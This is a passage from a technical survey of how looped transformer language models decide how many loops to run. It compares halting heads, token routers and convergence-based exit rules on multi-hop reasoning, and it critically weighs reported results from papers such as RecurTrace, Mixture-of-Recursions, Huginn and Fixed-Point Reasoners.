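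PonderNet's loss alone did not solve this. With β = 0.01, tokens still ran more than six of the eight loops, even at a threshold of only 5 percent. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how PonderNet weights each loop's loss by its stopping probability. Training therefore improves only the loops where the head is already likely to stop, and the early loops never become good places to stop. Raising β to 0.1 forced more probability onto early loops. Tokens then ran about three loops at a threshold of 30 percent, and the models predicted text better than models without a halting head that ran the same number of loops.

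With β = 1, however, the head gave every token practically the same depth. So the prior's weight matters a great deal in these models, even though the prior's average hardly mattered on parity. The weight must be large enough to make the model stop early but small enough to let it adapt. ACT's time penalty was also hard to set, and only two of the seven values tried made the depth vary between tokens.

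Wu and colleagues also tested whether the head assigns loops where they help. In the 140-million-parameter model with β = 0.1, they kept the same set of loop counts but assigned them to tokens at random. The prediction loss rose from 1.2202 to 1.2285 bits per byte, which erased about two-fifths of the model's lead over the one without a halting head. So the head does assign loops where they help, at least to a degree. However, the test used ordinary text, where nobody knows how many hops a token needs.

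### RecurTrace and the collapse to one loop

In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared PonderNet and ACT with a halting head that learns from measured benefits. They froze the weights of trained Qwen3 language models and made three middle layers repeat. They also added a small attention module that lets each token read its own states from up to three earlier loops. After training this module, they froze it too and trained only the halting head, which picks one loop count per question.

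The training labels come from an oracle that has access to the correct answer. For each training example, it computes the loss after every loop from 1 to 16 and marks "continue" after loop t if some later loop lowers the loss by more than 0.01. The head learns to predict these labels from the current state. Training uses no prior and no penalty for extra loops.

The main comparison used 2,400 math word problems from the MathQA dataset and a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

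| Method | Accuracy | Average loops |
|---|---|---|
| Always one loop | 49.96% | 1.00 |
| Always two loops | 54.71% | 2.00 |
| Always eight loops | 53.62% | 8.00 |
| ACT or PonderNet | 49.96% | 1.00 |
| ACT or PonderNet, minimum of two loops | 54.71% | 2.00 |
| RecurTrace, minimum of two loops | 56.92% | 2.04 |

ACT and PonderNet both stopped after the first loop on every question. Wang, Feng and colleagues tried three penalty strengths for each, and all six settings averaged 1.0 loops. With a minimum of two loops, both methods always stopped at two.

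The collapse is weak evidence about PonderNet as Banino and colleagues designed it. Wang, Feng and colleagues attribute it to fitting the head onto a frozen network, where training can't change the states to make later loops useful. Their versions also replaced the prediction loss at each loop with the distance between that loop and the oracle's best depth. They also blame the pressure to stop early, but that explanation fits PonderNet poorly because its prior had λ_p = 0.2, an average of five loops before any cap, which should have pulled the head away from stopping at one. The substitute loss and the frozen network seem more likely causes.

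Without the two-loop minimum, RecurTrace's own halting head also nearly collapsed to one loop. At the threshold used for the main result, it averaged 1.06 loops and got about 50 percent right, the same as ACT and PonderNet. Wang, Feng and colleagues tried six thresholds without the minimum, and none beat a fixed two loops. Most of the improvement over one loop therefore comes from the hand-set minimum, and the head adds the remaining 2.2 points.

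Those points come from very few questions. With the minimum in place, 2,335 of the 2,400 questions (97.3 percent) stopped at two loops. Another 48 took three loops, 10 took four, and 7 took between five and eight. Among the 65 questions that took more than two loops, 56 answers changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong, which accounts for the whole gain over a fixed two loops.

The halting head is selective, but it does not generally run longer on harder questions. Questions the model got wrong after one loop received only 0.06 more loops on average than those it got right. A lower threshold without the minimum widened the gap to 0.6 loops, but accuracy fell to 53.6 percent. The original gap was probably small because the model cannot answer most hard questions at any depth. Of the 1,087 questions it got wrong with two loops, it answered only 151 correctly at any loop count from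 1 to 16. A head that adds loops where they help should not add them for most of the others. Likewise, it should run more loops on a three-hop question than on a two-hop one only if the extra loops help the model answer it.

In RecurTrace, Wang, Feng and colleagues also trained heads for five other datasets, this time without a minimum. The highest average was 2.76 loops on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, compared with 1.88 on the math problems of MATH and 1.06 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. This is the order one would hope for, but each dataset had its own head and threshold, so the averages don't come from one rule applied to different questions.

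They also built a pointer-chasing task with 2 to 16 hops, but for chains longer than those in training, they set the number of loops equal to the number of hops by hand. The model got 84.6 percent of these longer chains right, and 89.3 percent without the added attention module. The results show that the model can make use of one loop per hop, but leave open whether it would have run that many loops if the halting head had controlled the number.

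### Halting inside each layer

Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, applied PonderNet's formula within each layer of 12-layer language models with about 200 million parameters. Each layer has its own halting unit and can repeat up to three, five or seven times. Most of the models were trained with no prior and no penalty for extra loops. A layer's output is an average of its states, weighted by the stopping probabilities. The loop counts are therefore expected values, of the kind that Wu and colleagues found to be a poor guide to the computation a model needs.

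Early layers ended up with few expected loops and later layers with more. The increase began only when the model's prediction loss had fallen to about 3.27, regardless of the maximum number of loops. This suggests that repetition becomes useful only once a model has learned a fair amount of language.

Looping helped mainly with math. With up to three loops per layer, the loss on math problems fell from 2.163 to 1.687 bits per byte. An ordinary 36-layer model, which does about as much computation, reached 1.801. On commonsense questions, looping raised accuracy only from 47.7 to 50.1 percent, while the 36-layer model reached 52.3. Adding trained memory slots to the looped model raised its commonsense accuracy to 51.1 percent at best and lowered the math loss further, to 1.616. Frey and colleagues conclude that loops help a model manipulate information but don't make up for missing storage.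 They measured math by the loss on the correct answer, not by how often the model produced it, so the number of problems solved may not improve as much as the loss.

The results give the number of loops for each layer but not for each question, so they don't show whether some questions got more loops than others. The design is also poorly suited to chaining facts stored in the weights. Each layer repeats on its own output, and the state never returns from an upper layer to a lower one, so the late-bridge problem remains.

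## Mixture-of-depths and mixture-of-recursions routing

A halting rule such as ACT or PonderNet lets a model run longer on some questions than on others. A router instead picks which tokens go through a block of layers and which skip it, and the designer usually sets in advance how many can go through. This keeps the amount of computation predictable but limits how closely it can follow the number of hops.

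### How mixture-of-depths selects tokens

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, added routers to an ordinary transformer, one without loops. At a routed block, the router gives each token a score

rᵢ = w·xᵢ

where xᵢ is the token's hidden state and w a set of trained weights. The block processes only the k tokens with the highest scores, and each of these gets the new state

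rᵢ × f(xᵢ) + xᵢ

where f stands for the block's usual computation, including attention to the other selected tokens. All other tokens keep the state xᵢ, which travels past the block on the residual connection, the path that carries a state forward unchanged. Picking the top k has no useful gradient of its own. But because the score multiplies the block's output, training can still adjust w.

The number k is the block's capacity. Raposo and colleagues got the best results by routing at every other block with a capacity of 12.5 percent, so that 256 of 2,048 tokens went through each routed block and the rest skipped it. A 220-million-parameter model of this kind slightly outperformed an ordinary model of the same size, and its training steps ran about 60 percent faster. Models with random scores did much worse, so the router's choice of tokens matters.

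Top-k selection is a problem during text generation because whether a token ranks in the top k depends on the scores of later tokens, which don't exist yet. Raposo and colleagues tested two fixes. The first adds a training loss that pushes a token's score, after a sigmoid, above 0.5 if the token is in the top k and below 0.5 otherwise. The model can then route each token using only that token's score, but the added loss worsens the main training objective by 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The second trains a small separate network to predict from a token's state whether it will be in the top k. This doesn't affect the main objective, and the predictions soon reached at least 97 percent accuracy.

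### Why one hop and four hops cost the same

Consider a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a model with 24 blocks, half of which route at 12.5 percent capacity. Each ordinary block processes all 1,000 tokens and each routed block processes 125, which makes

12 × 1,000 + 12 × 125 = 13,500

token updates, compared with 24,000 in a model without routing. The content of the prompt does not enter into this sum. A one-hop question and a four-hop question of this length both get 13,500 updates, or 13.5 blocks per token. Dehghani and colleagues' measure for the Universal Transformer, average depth over all positions, would therefore be the same for both questions, whatever the router had learned.

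The router can still move computation between tokens, and each token goes through at least 12 blocks and at most 24. The last relation word of a question might go through 15 blocks when the question has one hop and all 24 when it has four. Other tokens would then have to give up nine updates in total, which is easy in a long prompt. A router can therefore respond to hops despite the fixed budget, but the response can only show up in the block counts for individual tokens.

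A longer prompt can also produce a misleading increase in the number of tokens processed. If the four-hop prompt has 1,040 tokens, each routed block processes 130 of them, and the total rises even if routing doesn't depend on the number of hops.

During generation the budget is slightly less strict, because both fixes route each token separately and a prompt with many high-scoring tokens could exceed 12.5 percent. But the training target is still the top k tokens of each sequence, so exceeding the budget would be an error relative to that target.

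Mixture-of-depths has a separate problem when the facts are in the weights. It does not reuse its blocks, so a routed token gets more layers but never a second pass over the same stored facts, and the late-bridge problem remains. Routing could make this worse if a token skips the block that stores the fact it needs. A token that skips some blocks can rejoin later and read from tokens that went through all of them, which may help a little. Under the Universal Transformer's per-position halting, by contrast, a stopped position never resumes.

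### Routing tokens to a number of passes

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Recursions*, applied routing to a looped model. The first and last layers have their own weights, and the layers between them form a shared block, which a token can pass through up to two, three or four times, depending on the model. A second pass through the block can therefore use the same stored facts again. Bae and colleagues compared two kinds of router.

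In expert-choice routing, a router scores the tokens before each pass and selects a fixed share of them to continue. With up to three passes, all tokens take the first, two-thirds take the second and one-third take the third. A token that drops out can't return. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore gets 1,000 + 667 + 333 = 2,000 passes whatever question it contains, so the fixed-budget argument applies here too. Raising the share for a hard question after training is difficult, because the trained router's scores cluster near 0 and 1, leaving few borderline tokens to add.

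In token-choice routing, the router reads each token's state once, before the first pass, and assigns the token one, two or three passes. Prompts have no individual quota, so 1,000 tokens can receive from 1,000 to 3,000 passes in total. Only this version lets a query's total vary, although training includes a balancing loss that favors equal use of the three depths. Its weakness is that the router assigns the number of passes before the shared block has retrieved any information. An expert-choice router reads the state after every pass and could in principle detect an unfinished chain of hops, but it can select only a fixed number of tokens for each pass.

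A design that tracked hops well would need to check progress after each pass and be able to use more computation in total. A constant threshold would allow both. *MoR-MLLM* (2026), which extends the method to models that process images as well as text, describes expert-choice routing as a threshold on the score at each pass. But in Bae and colleagues' version, the threshold is a percentile of the scores, which amounts to a quota.

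Token-choice routing can also operate without any information about the chain. In *T-LoopFormer* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the router's only inputs are the token's embedding and position, before any layer has added context. For a given maximum depth, the word "spouse" in ninth position gets the same number of loops in every question, whether it is the first relation in the chain or the fourth. The total number of loops could still rise with hops if relation words tend to get many loops, because longer chains contain more of them. Such a router can still be useful for ordinary text. The model averaged 3.69 loops out of a possible eight, and removing the router raised its perplexity by 2.12 from about 20.

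Bae and colleagues trained their models on educational web text and tested them on six general benchmarks. These are the results for up to three passes:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Prediction loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 315M | 20B | 16.5 | 2.782 | 42.3% |
| Three passes for every token | 118M | 20B | 16.5 | 2.847 | 41.5% |
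| Expert-choice | 118M | 20B | 11.0 | 2.825 | 41.8% |
| Expert-choice | 118M | 30B | 16.5 | 2.793 | 42.6% |
| Token-choice | 118M | 30B | 16.5 | 2.916 | 40.0% |

On the same data, expert-choice routing did slightly better than giving every token three passes, with a third less computation. Token-choice routing, which lets a query's total number of passes vary, was clearly weaker than expert-choice routing and came last, despite seeing more data than the model with three fixed passes. Bae and colleagues did not group the benchmark questions by number of hops, and they left it to future work to match the number of passes to the complexity of the reasoning.

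### Which tokens get more computation

Bae and colleagues examined which tokens get more passes in only one example text. "People", "Drugs" and the end of "defensively confident" took three passes, function words and punctuation such as "and" took two, and words of moderate importance usually took one. They conclude that depth closely follows a token's importance to the meaning, but this doesn't quite fit their own description, since "and" got more passes than words that matter more.

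Other routers give more computation to tokens where the next word is hard to predict. Raposo and colleagues saw signs of this in a preliminary analysis. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) found the same pattern with a router that targets an average depth set for each request. In *Think-at-Hard* (2025), which gives selected tokens a second pass, "But" and "So" got one most often. Many different continuations can follow these words. In *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026), models with 5 to 6 million parameters skipped more computation on copying than on sorting, and more on spaces and punctuation than on letters in the middle of a word.

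All this is expected from training on next-word prediction, and it is only loosely related to the number of hops. The next word may well be hard to predict after the last word of a four-hop question, but it is also hard to predict after "But", which requires no lookup.

Tokens that need more computation can also fail to receive more of it. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) sorted tokens by their prediction loss before the loops began. Over six loops, the loss fell by 5.02 nats (a unit of prediction loss) for the hardest tenth and by 0.49 for the easiest. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because an easy token has little loss to remove. But the value of the gate that controls how much each loop changes a token's state was almost uncorrelated with the token's loss (−0.07 to −0.04).

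*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) measured when each token's prediction settles in a small looped model trained without a router. Whitespace settled first and content words last. The median token had settled by loop 6, and about a tenth of tokens were still changing at loop 8. Logan then trained a simple router to predict from a token's current state whether its top prediction would still change. Matching the quality of eight loops for every token took an average of 7.99 loops per token with the router, and 4.94 with an untrained rule that stopped each token once its prediction had settled. This is a single training run and a very simple router, but it suggests that a token's depth is easier to observe as the model runs than to predict.

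### Routing and the bridge entity

No published study appears to compare a router's decisions with the number of hops in a question or with the position of the bridge entity, though some come close. *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) tested looped models on the letter puzzle that Sanford and colleagues analyzed, but always with 32 hops, so it could not show whether allocation changes with the number of hops. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) always sets the number of loops by hand and leaves open whether a router could choose it. Popescu and colleagues compare difficulty with exit depth, but they use exit gates and confidence rules, not token routers.

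It is fairly clear, however, that the extra passes would have to go to the positions of the relations in the query. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) examined the looped models of Kohli and colleagues, which chain facts stored in their weights. Each query is a starting entity followed by a list of relations, such as "Imagine, performer, spouse". Each bridge entity appears at the position of the relation that produces it, so John Lennon would appear at "performer" and the answer at "spouse".

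These states also affect the model's answer. In ten-hop chains, Massoli and colleagues replaced the part of one relation token's state that encodes the bridge entity with the same part from a different chain. When they did this at any of loops 2 to 5, the model gave the answer implied by the new entity in 79 to 97 percent of cases. Random changes of the same size produced that answer far less often. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity by another route, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5 percent of cases.

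The router must therefore keep both the token that needs the bridge entity and the token that holds it active. In one of Bae and colleagues' designs, a token on its second pass can attend only to other tokens on their second pass. If "performer" exits after the first pass, "spouse" can't retrieve John Lennon from it on the second. At one hop per pass, the relation words of a four-hop question would need 2, 3, 4 and 4 passes, a total of 13, while a one-hop question would need one pass for its only relation word.

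The other design saves memory by having every pass reuse the attention keys and values that the first pass stored. If a bridge entity emerged at one position during the second pass, the other positions could not read it, which seems like a serious handicap for questions with many hops. Sharing lowered the three-pass model's accuracy on general benchmarks by only 0.7 points, from 42.6 to 41.9 percent, but those benchmarks were not designed to test multi-hop reasoning.

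Routing by hops would show up as a rise in the number of passes at the final relation token as the chain gets longer, in queries of matched length. The final relation word and its position should also stay the same, so that a router like T-LoopFormer's could not produce the rise. With expert-choice routing, the prompts should be fairly long. In a nine-token query with a maximum of three passes, the quota sends exactly three tokens through the third pass even if the question has only one hop, and a four-hop question would have four relation words but only three places for them.

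## Huginn and stopping when the prediction settles

Halting units and routers have to learn when more computation will help, and they are hard to train. A simpler option is to train a looped model without a stopping mechanism, then stop the loop once the model's prediction no longer changes. Logan's untrained rule, which beat a trained router in a small model, works this way. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* and tried it on Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters.

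### A core that runs a random number of times

Huginn has eight layers. Two input layers, called the prelude, turn the text into an embedding e. Four core layers form the loop, and two output layers, called the coda, turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. With r loops, the text passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, which is 132 layers for 32 loops.

The loop starts from a random state s₀ and computes

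sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

where R is the core. The embedding enters again at every loop. If it entered only at the start, the result would depend on the starting state, and the process would not be stable. With the text always present, the state tends towards a result that depends on the text alone. Geiping and colleagues checked this by starting from several random states, and the trajectories were similar.

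Huginn is trained with a random number of loops, which averages 32 and is usually somewhat lower but occasionally much higher. Every text in a batch gets the same number, so training doesn't teach the model to use fewer loops on easy text. The model learns only to give usable predictions after many different numbers of loops, and the researchers set the rule for when to stop.

### The KL exit rule

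After each loop, the coda computes a probability for every possible next token. The exit rule compares these probabilities with those from the previous loop, using the same KL divergence that appears in PonderNet's loss:

KL(pᵢ ‖ pᵢ₋₁) = Σ pᵢ(x) × ln(pᵢ(x) / pᵢ₋₁(x))

The sum runs over all tokens x. When the divergence falls below 0.0005, the model outputs a token and moves on to the next one.

Suppose the prompt is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and treat all tokens other than "Yoko" and "John" as one.

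| Loop | Yoko | John | Everything else | KL from previous loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.0218 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.0003 |

At loop 7 the three terms are about 0.108, −0.068 and −0.018, and their sum is more than 40 times the threshold. At loop 8 the probabilities have hardly changed, so the model stops and outputs "Yoko".

### Which questions take more steps

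Geiping and colleagues applied the rule to the first 50 questions from several categories of the exam benchmark MMLU and let the model answer in free-form chat. The model stopped earliest on high school mathematics and took 3.5 more steps on average on moral scenarios. Early stopping lowered the score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56.

These averages don't measure hops, and their order isn't what hop counts would predict, since math problems usually need several dependent steps. The averages cover every token of a written answer, so a math solution can spread its steps over many tokens that are each easy to predict. The extra iterations on moral scenarios aren't evidence of successful reasoning, since Huginn scored only 31.4 percent on MMLU as a whole with 32 iterations, and guessing gives 25 percent.

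Tests with fixed loop counts are better evidence of required depth than the exit rule. After 8 loops, Huginn came close to its best score on HellaSwag, where it has to pick the right ending for a passage. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, it kept improving with more loops. Yet in a separate experiment, the exit rule gave math the fewest loops. The questions and formats differed, but this is still a reason not to treat the rule's step counts as a measure of what a task requires.

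The number of useful loops also depends on the amount of context. On ARC-Challenge science questions, accuracy leveled off after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples in the prompt, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The questions were the same each time, so the number of hops did not change.

Step counts also depend on the loop's starting state. When Geiping and colleagues started each token from the previous token's final state instead of a random one, the average fell by one or two steps. *FlyingStart* (2026) trains a network to supply the starting state. With a rule that stops when the hidden state changes little, this used 1.7 fewer loops per token on Huginn at the same accuracy. These reductions are large compared with a gap of 3.5 steps between subjects.

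The number of loops used in training may also matter. Logan trained two small models of Huginn's design, one with an average of four loops and one with eight, and each stopped improving at about its training average. In the eight-loop model, the average KL divergence fell from 0.39 at loop 2 to 0.00054 at loop 8, almost exactly Huginn's threshold. The two models also differed in size and training text, so this evidence is only suggestive.

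### Looking for the intermediate step

If Huginn worked through a problem one step per loop, an intermediate result should become readable in its hidden states before the final answer does. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for this in small calculations such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. They instructed the model to answer directly and ran it for 16 loops. They converted the hidden states into token scores, either directly (the logit lens) or after passing them through the coda (the coda lens).

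Huginn got only 19 percent of 2,000 such questions right. Lu and colleagues analyzed 67 correct ones in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. Both digits moved up the ranking of likely tokens within the first few loops, and the final result was generally ahead from the start. In most examples the two swapped places around loop 6, which might mean the model was re-evaluating its answer. There was no clear phase in which the intermediate result came first.

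This is fairly weak evidence against step-by-step computation, because the two lenses often disagree. On the output of the last core layer, the logit lens gives unrelated words such as "friendships" while the coda lens gives digits, and on the first core layer this is reversed, with the logit lens giving digits. Lu and colleagues do not rule out that an intermediate result is present in a form that neither lens decodes. With accuracy this low, some of the 67 correct answers may also be lucky guesses.

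Their other result, which does not depend on a lens, comes from GSM8K problems that Huginn had to answer without writing out any steps. Accuracy rose from 3.1 percent with 4 loops to 4.9 percent with 32, and was no higher with 256. With written steps it was 24.9 percent under strict scoring, so extra loops helped far less than writing out the steps.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses another way of reading hidden states and includes a few two-hop prompts. For "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", "Tokyo" was readable in Huginn's state by loop 2 or 3 and stayed readable through loop 16. For a prompt about the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "French" was readable by loop 3, but that is closer to the bridge entity, France, than to the answer. These are single examples with no one-hop prompts for comparison. But if the model completes two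 hops in two or three loops, the second hop can add only a loop or two, which is less than the difference between two MMLU subjects.

### Stopping on the hidden state

The KL rule has to run the coda after every loop, and the coda has half as many layers as the core. Measuring how far the hidden state moved takes less compute. *FlyingStart* found that a rule based on this measure, used on Huginn with an ordinary random start, could cut the average to 46.8 layers per token, or between 10 and 11 loops, without a significant loss of accuracy. The next setting, which used less compute, lost accuracy.

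The hidden state does not always converge. Geiping and colleagues found that the states for many tokens converge to a point, but the state for the number 3 in one math problem orbited, and the state for "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction. A halting rule based on how far the state moves at each step may never stop on an orbiting state, even if the prediction stays the same.

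Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, proposed measuring how much the steps themselves change. They trained a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 in which three groups of layers loop separately. The steps shrank quickly, within 5 to 10 loops, but kept changing direction, so the state moved in a spiral. If Δₖ is the step taken at loop k, their "acceleration" is

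aₖ = ‖Δₖ − Δₖ₋₁‖

and a group stops looping when aₖ is below a threshold twice in a row. Raising the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds, with almost no effect on how well the model predicted text. The KL rule preserved quality too but was slower. A rule based on step size lost quality at thresholds above 0.001.

It isn't clear that the advantage comes from using acceleration. At the angles Pappone and colleagues report, the difference between two equally long steps is about 0.84 to 1.0 times the length of one step, so acceleration and step length are nearly the same size. Requiring two low readings in a row may account for much of the advantage. The rule would also stop a state that drifts at constant speed in a straight line, however far it still had to go, because its acceleration is zero. The tests used ordinary web text and didn't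 measure hops or reasoning.

### Halting at a fixed point

A state z is a fixed point if another loop leaves it unchanged, so that z = f(z; x) for the input x. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, built a looped transformer with 7 million parameters, FPRM, that halts when it gets close to such a point. After each loop they compute a relative residual,

r = max|f(z; x) − z| / max|f(z; x)|

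where each maximum is over all entries of the state, and stop when r falls below 0.1. Unlike Huginn, FPRM also uses its halting rule during training.

Some states oscillate around a fixed point without reaching it. For example, f(z) = 2 − z has a fixed point at 1, but a loop starting from 0 alternates between 2 and 0 forever. Averaging each new value with the old one gives 1 immediately. FPRM does something similar, replacing z with ηf(z; x) + (1 − η)z and lowering η whenever the residual stops improving. It also stops if η becomes very small, so a halt does not always mean the state has settled.

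FPRM solved 94.2 percent of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and 87.0 percent of a set of hard mazes. On Sudokus with more empty cells, the residual fell more slowly and the model ran longer. Accuracy stopped improving at about the depth where the residual leveled off, which suggests the extra loops were useful. The hardest puzzles did not settle within the limit of 10,000 layers.

A state-tracking task is closer to a test of hop count. The model reads a list of rearrangements of five objects and works out the final order, applying each rearrangement to the result of the one before. Movahedi and colleagues trained on lists of up to 32 rearrangements and tested on up to 128. The number of loops rose smoothly with list length. At 128 rearrangements, FPRM averaged 120 loops on one version of the task and 140 on the other, or about one loop per rearrangement, and got 98 to 99 percent right. On the first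 version, a competing looped model was 91 percent accurate with a fixed number of loops but only 65 percent accurate with its own ACT-style halting.

This is good evidence that settling time can grow with the length of a computation, but it does not isolate hops, because each added rearrangement also lengthens the input. The number of loops also depends on the method the model learned. The first version has a solution whose depth grows only logarithmically, much like pointer doubling, but FPRM did not learn it. Movahedi and colleagues did not test natural language, and the approach may not carry over to every looped language model. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that Huginn's states approach fixed points but those of the Ouro models do not.

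### Settling on a wrong answer

All these rules measure change, not correctness. Swapping "Yoko" and "John" in the worked example leaves every KL value the same. The rule still stops at loop 8, but the model outputs the bridge entity, having completed only the first hop.

The rule can also stop too early when the prediction is changing slowly. Suppose only two answers are possible and the probability of the right one starts at 0.45 and rises by 0.01 per loop. The KL divergence of the first step is about 0.0002, so the rule stops immediately, although the right answer would have become the more likely one within six loops. The rule could also stop too early if the prediction pauses while the network is still working on a later hop. In one experiment with synthetic fact chains, the KL rule did stop too early.

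*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) provides direct evidence of false settling in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small looped network that solves puzzles. The paper found both true and false fixed points for the same puzzle. In one Sudoku-style run, the state reached the false point first, stayed there for a while and then jumped to the true one. A rule that halts the loop when the state stops changing would have ended this run on the wrong answer. From some starting states the model found the solution in one or two steps, and from others it stayed at the false point indefinitely.

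Making a model settle more reliably doesn't necessarily help it find the solution. If every loop shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a constant factor, the model always converges to a single fixed point, but that point may not be the solution. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), a follow-up to FPRM, shows this by varying how strongly the input enters at each loop. At high strengths, the state converged within a few loops to a unique fixed point that no longer solved the puzzle.

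The same follow-up found that FPRM halted on 950 of 1,000 mazes. If it solved about 870 of them, in line with its published accuracy, it halted with a wrong answer on at least 80. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) describes a related model that settled on stable but incorrect grids for a few Sudokus.

False settling can distort a comparison between hop counts in either direction. If a model often settles early on a bridge entity, its average number of loops on three-hop questions will be too low. If its predictions on hard questions keep fluctuating, the average will be high even though the extra loops don't help. Averages that mix right and wrong answers are therefore a poor measure of how many loops a hop takes.

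## Looped transformers trained from scratch on multi-hop facts

Most tests of stopping rules use puzzles, exam questions or web text, where nobody knows how many hops a question needs. Kohli and colleagues instead trained looped transformers from scratch on a small set of invented facts and tested them on chains of known length. Longer chains took more loops, at roughly two hops per loop, and a stopping rule could adjust the number of loops to match. But the researchers wrote that rule and added it after training, so the models did not learn when to stop.

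### A world with exact hop counts

The world for the long-chain experiments has 200 entities and 10 relations. Every entity has one outgoing link for each relation, which makes 2,000 single facts. A k-hop query contains a starting entity and k relations, each with its own token, and the model must name the entity at the end of the chain. The facts are not in the query, so the model must retrieve them from its weights. The training loss covers only the final answer, so the model gets no direct signal about the bridge entities.

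The network is a four-layer block with no exit gate, and the query enters only once, before the first loop. Kohli and colleagues set some of its initial weights to zero so that the untrained block returns its input unchanged. When they used ordinary random weights instead, only some of five otherwise identical models trained with five loops benefited from extra loops at test time.

Some models ran for the same number of loops throughout training, from one to eight. For others, the number was drawn for each batch from a Poisson distribution with a mean of four, then clipped to between two and eight. About a quarter of batches therefore ran for two loops and a twentieth for eight. The draw did not depend on the queries in the batch, so training did not match the number of loops to the number of hops.

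Each model trained on a curriculum that began with single facts and two-hop queries. Once the model answered 95 percent of unseen two-hop queries correctly, the curriculum added three-hop queries, and so on until the model could no longer reach the threshold. The longest chain a model could learn is the highest number of hops at which it reached 95 percent.

An earlier version of the world produced misleadingly good results. Models trained on chains of up to 40 hops did well even on 80, including one trained with only four loops. To follow 40 hops, that model would have had to resolve ten per loop, or more than two per layer. To test whether it did, Kohli and colleagues took a 60-hop query and replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from another 60-hop query. Replacements near the end of the relation list mattered most. The model was guessing the answer from the last few relations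 and skipping most of the chain.

That shortcut works when many entities link to the same target. If many people share an employer and many employers share a city, a chain ending in "employer, city" leads to one of a few cities almost regardless of where it starts. In the final version, each relation is a permutation, meaning that no two entities share a target. Different starting entities then lead to different answers however long the chain is, so the last few relations are not enough to identify the answer.

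### Combining facts seen only singly

A separate two-hop experiment tested whether looping solves the late-bridge problem. It used a larger world with 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts. Five percent of the facts appeared in training only on their own, never in a two-hop query. The hardest test queries combined two of these facts.

The four-layer block failed on these queries when it ran only once. It learned to answer them after about 7,000 passes through the training data with two loops, and after about 2,000 with four. The queries had only two hops, so a model can learn faster with more loops than a query has hops.

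The hidden states show why the ordinary eight-layer network failed, even though it used as much computation as the two-loop model. On the hardest queries, the bridge entity became readable only around layer 7, and the answer never became readable. In the looped model, Kohli and colleagues found that states from every layer of the first loop, at the position of the first relation, affected the final answer. The second loop could then use the same weights to look up the second fact.

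Looping doesn't guarantee accurate multi-hop answers. *DiscoLoop* (2026) trained a plain looped transformer on two separate graphs with 5,000 facts each and gave it two-hop training questions from only the first. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions, but its accuracy stayed far from perfect, especially on the second graph, whose facts it had seen only individually. It had two training questions for every fact in the first graph, while Kohli and colleagues used about seven for every fact they combined. That difference might explain part of the gap between the two papers' results.

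### About two hops per loop

In the long-chain world, models trained with more loops generally learned longer chains:

| Loops in training | Longest chain learned | Hops per loop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 2.2 |
| 7 | 16 hops | 2.3 |
| 8 | 16 hops | 2.0 |
| Sampled from 2 to 8 | 22 hops | 2.8, assuming all eight loops |

The block has four layers, so a hop takes about two layers in the first three models and about one and a half in the last. Going from seven loops to eight made no difference, so these figures reflect what training achieved, not a strict limit of the architecture.

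Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned longer chains than one with four layers, which managed only two or three hops, but shorter chains than looped models with the same amount of computation. Some of that gap may come from the training settings, since Kohli and colleagues used a single learning rate throughout. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compared a four-layer block run eight times with an ordinary 32-layer network on a task where the model follows links listed in the prompt. At one learning rate, the looped model solved the task in all five runs and the ordinary network in none. At a lower rate, the ordinary network solved it in four of five runs.

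Most of the training time went into the shortest chains. The model with sampled loop counts needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master four hops, but comparatively few additional steps to reach 19. After it had learned 20 hops, training only on 21-hop queries raised its accuracy on them above 90 percent in as few as 50 steps. These results would fit a model that had learned a lookup procedure it could repeat, and they would be hard to explain if each chain length needed its own solution.

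Massoli and colleagues found more direct evidence of such a procedure by swapping bridge entities in the released models. The bridge entities became readable in the order of the chain as the loops progressed, and after a swap, the later entities changed to match within one more loop. These results also make it unlikely that longer chains take more loops only because their queries are longer. The queries alone can't rule out that explanation, since each extra hop adds exactly one token.

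### Extra loops at test time

If the procedure is repeatable, a model should be able to follow longer chains than it saw in training by running for more loops. None of the models could follow longer chains with the number of loops used in training, but those trained with at least five loops could when given more. The six-loop model went from 13 hops to 17, and the eight-loop model from 16 to 24.

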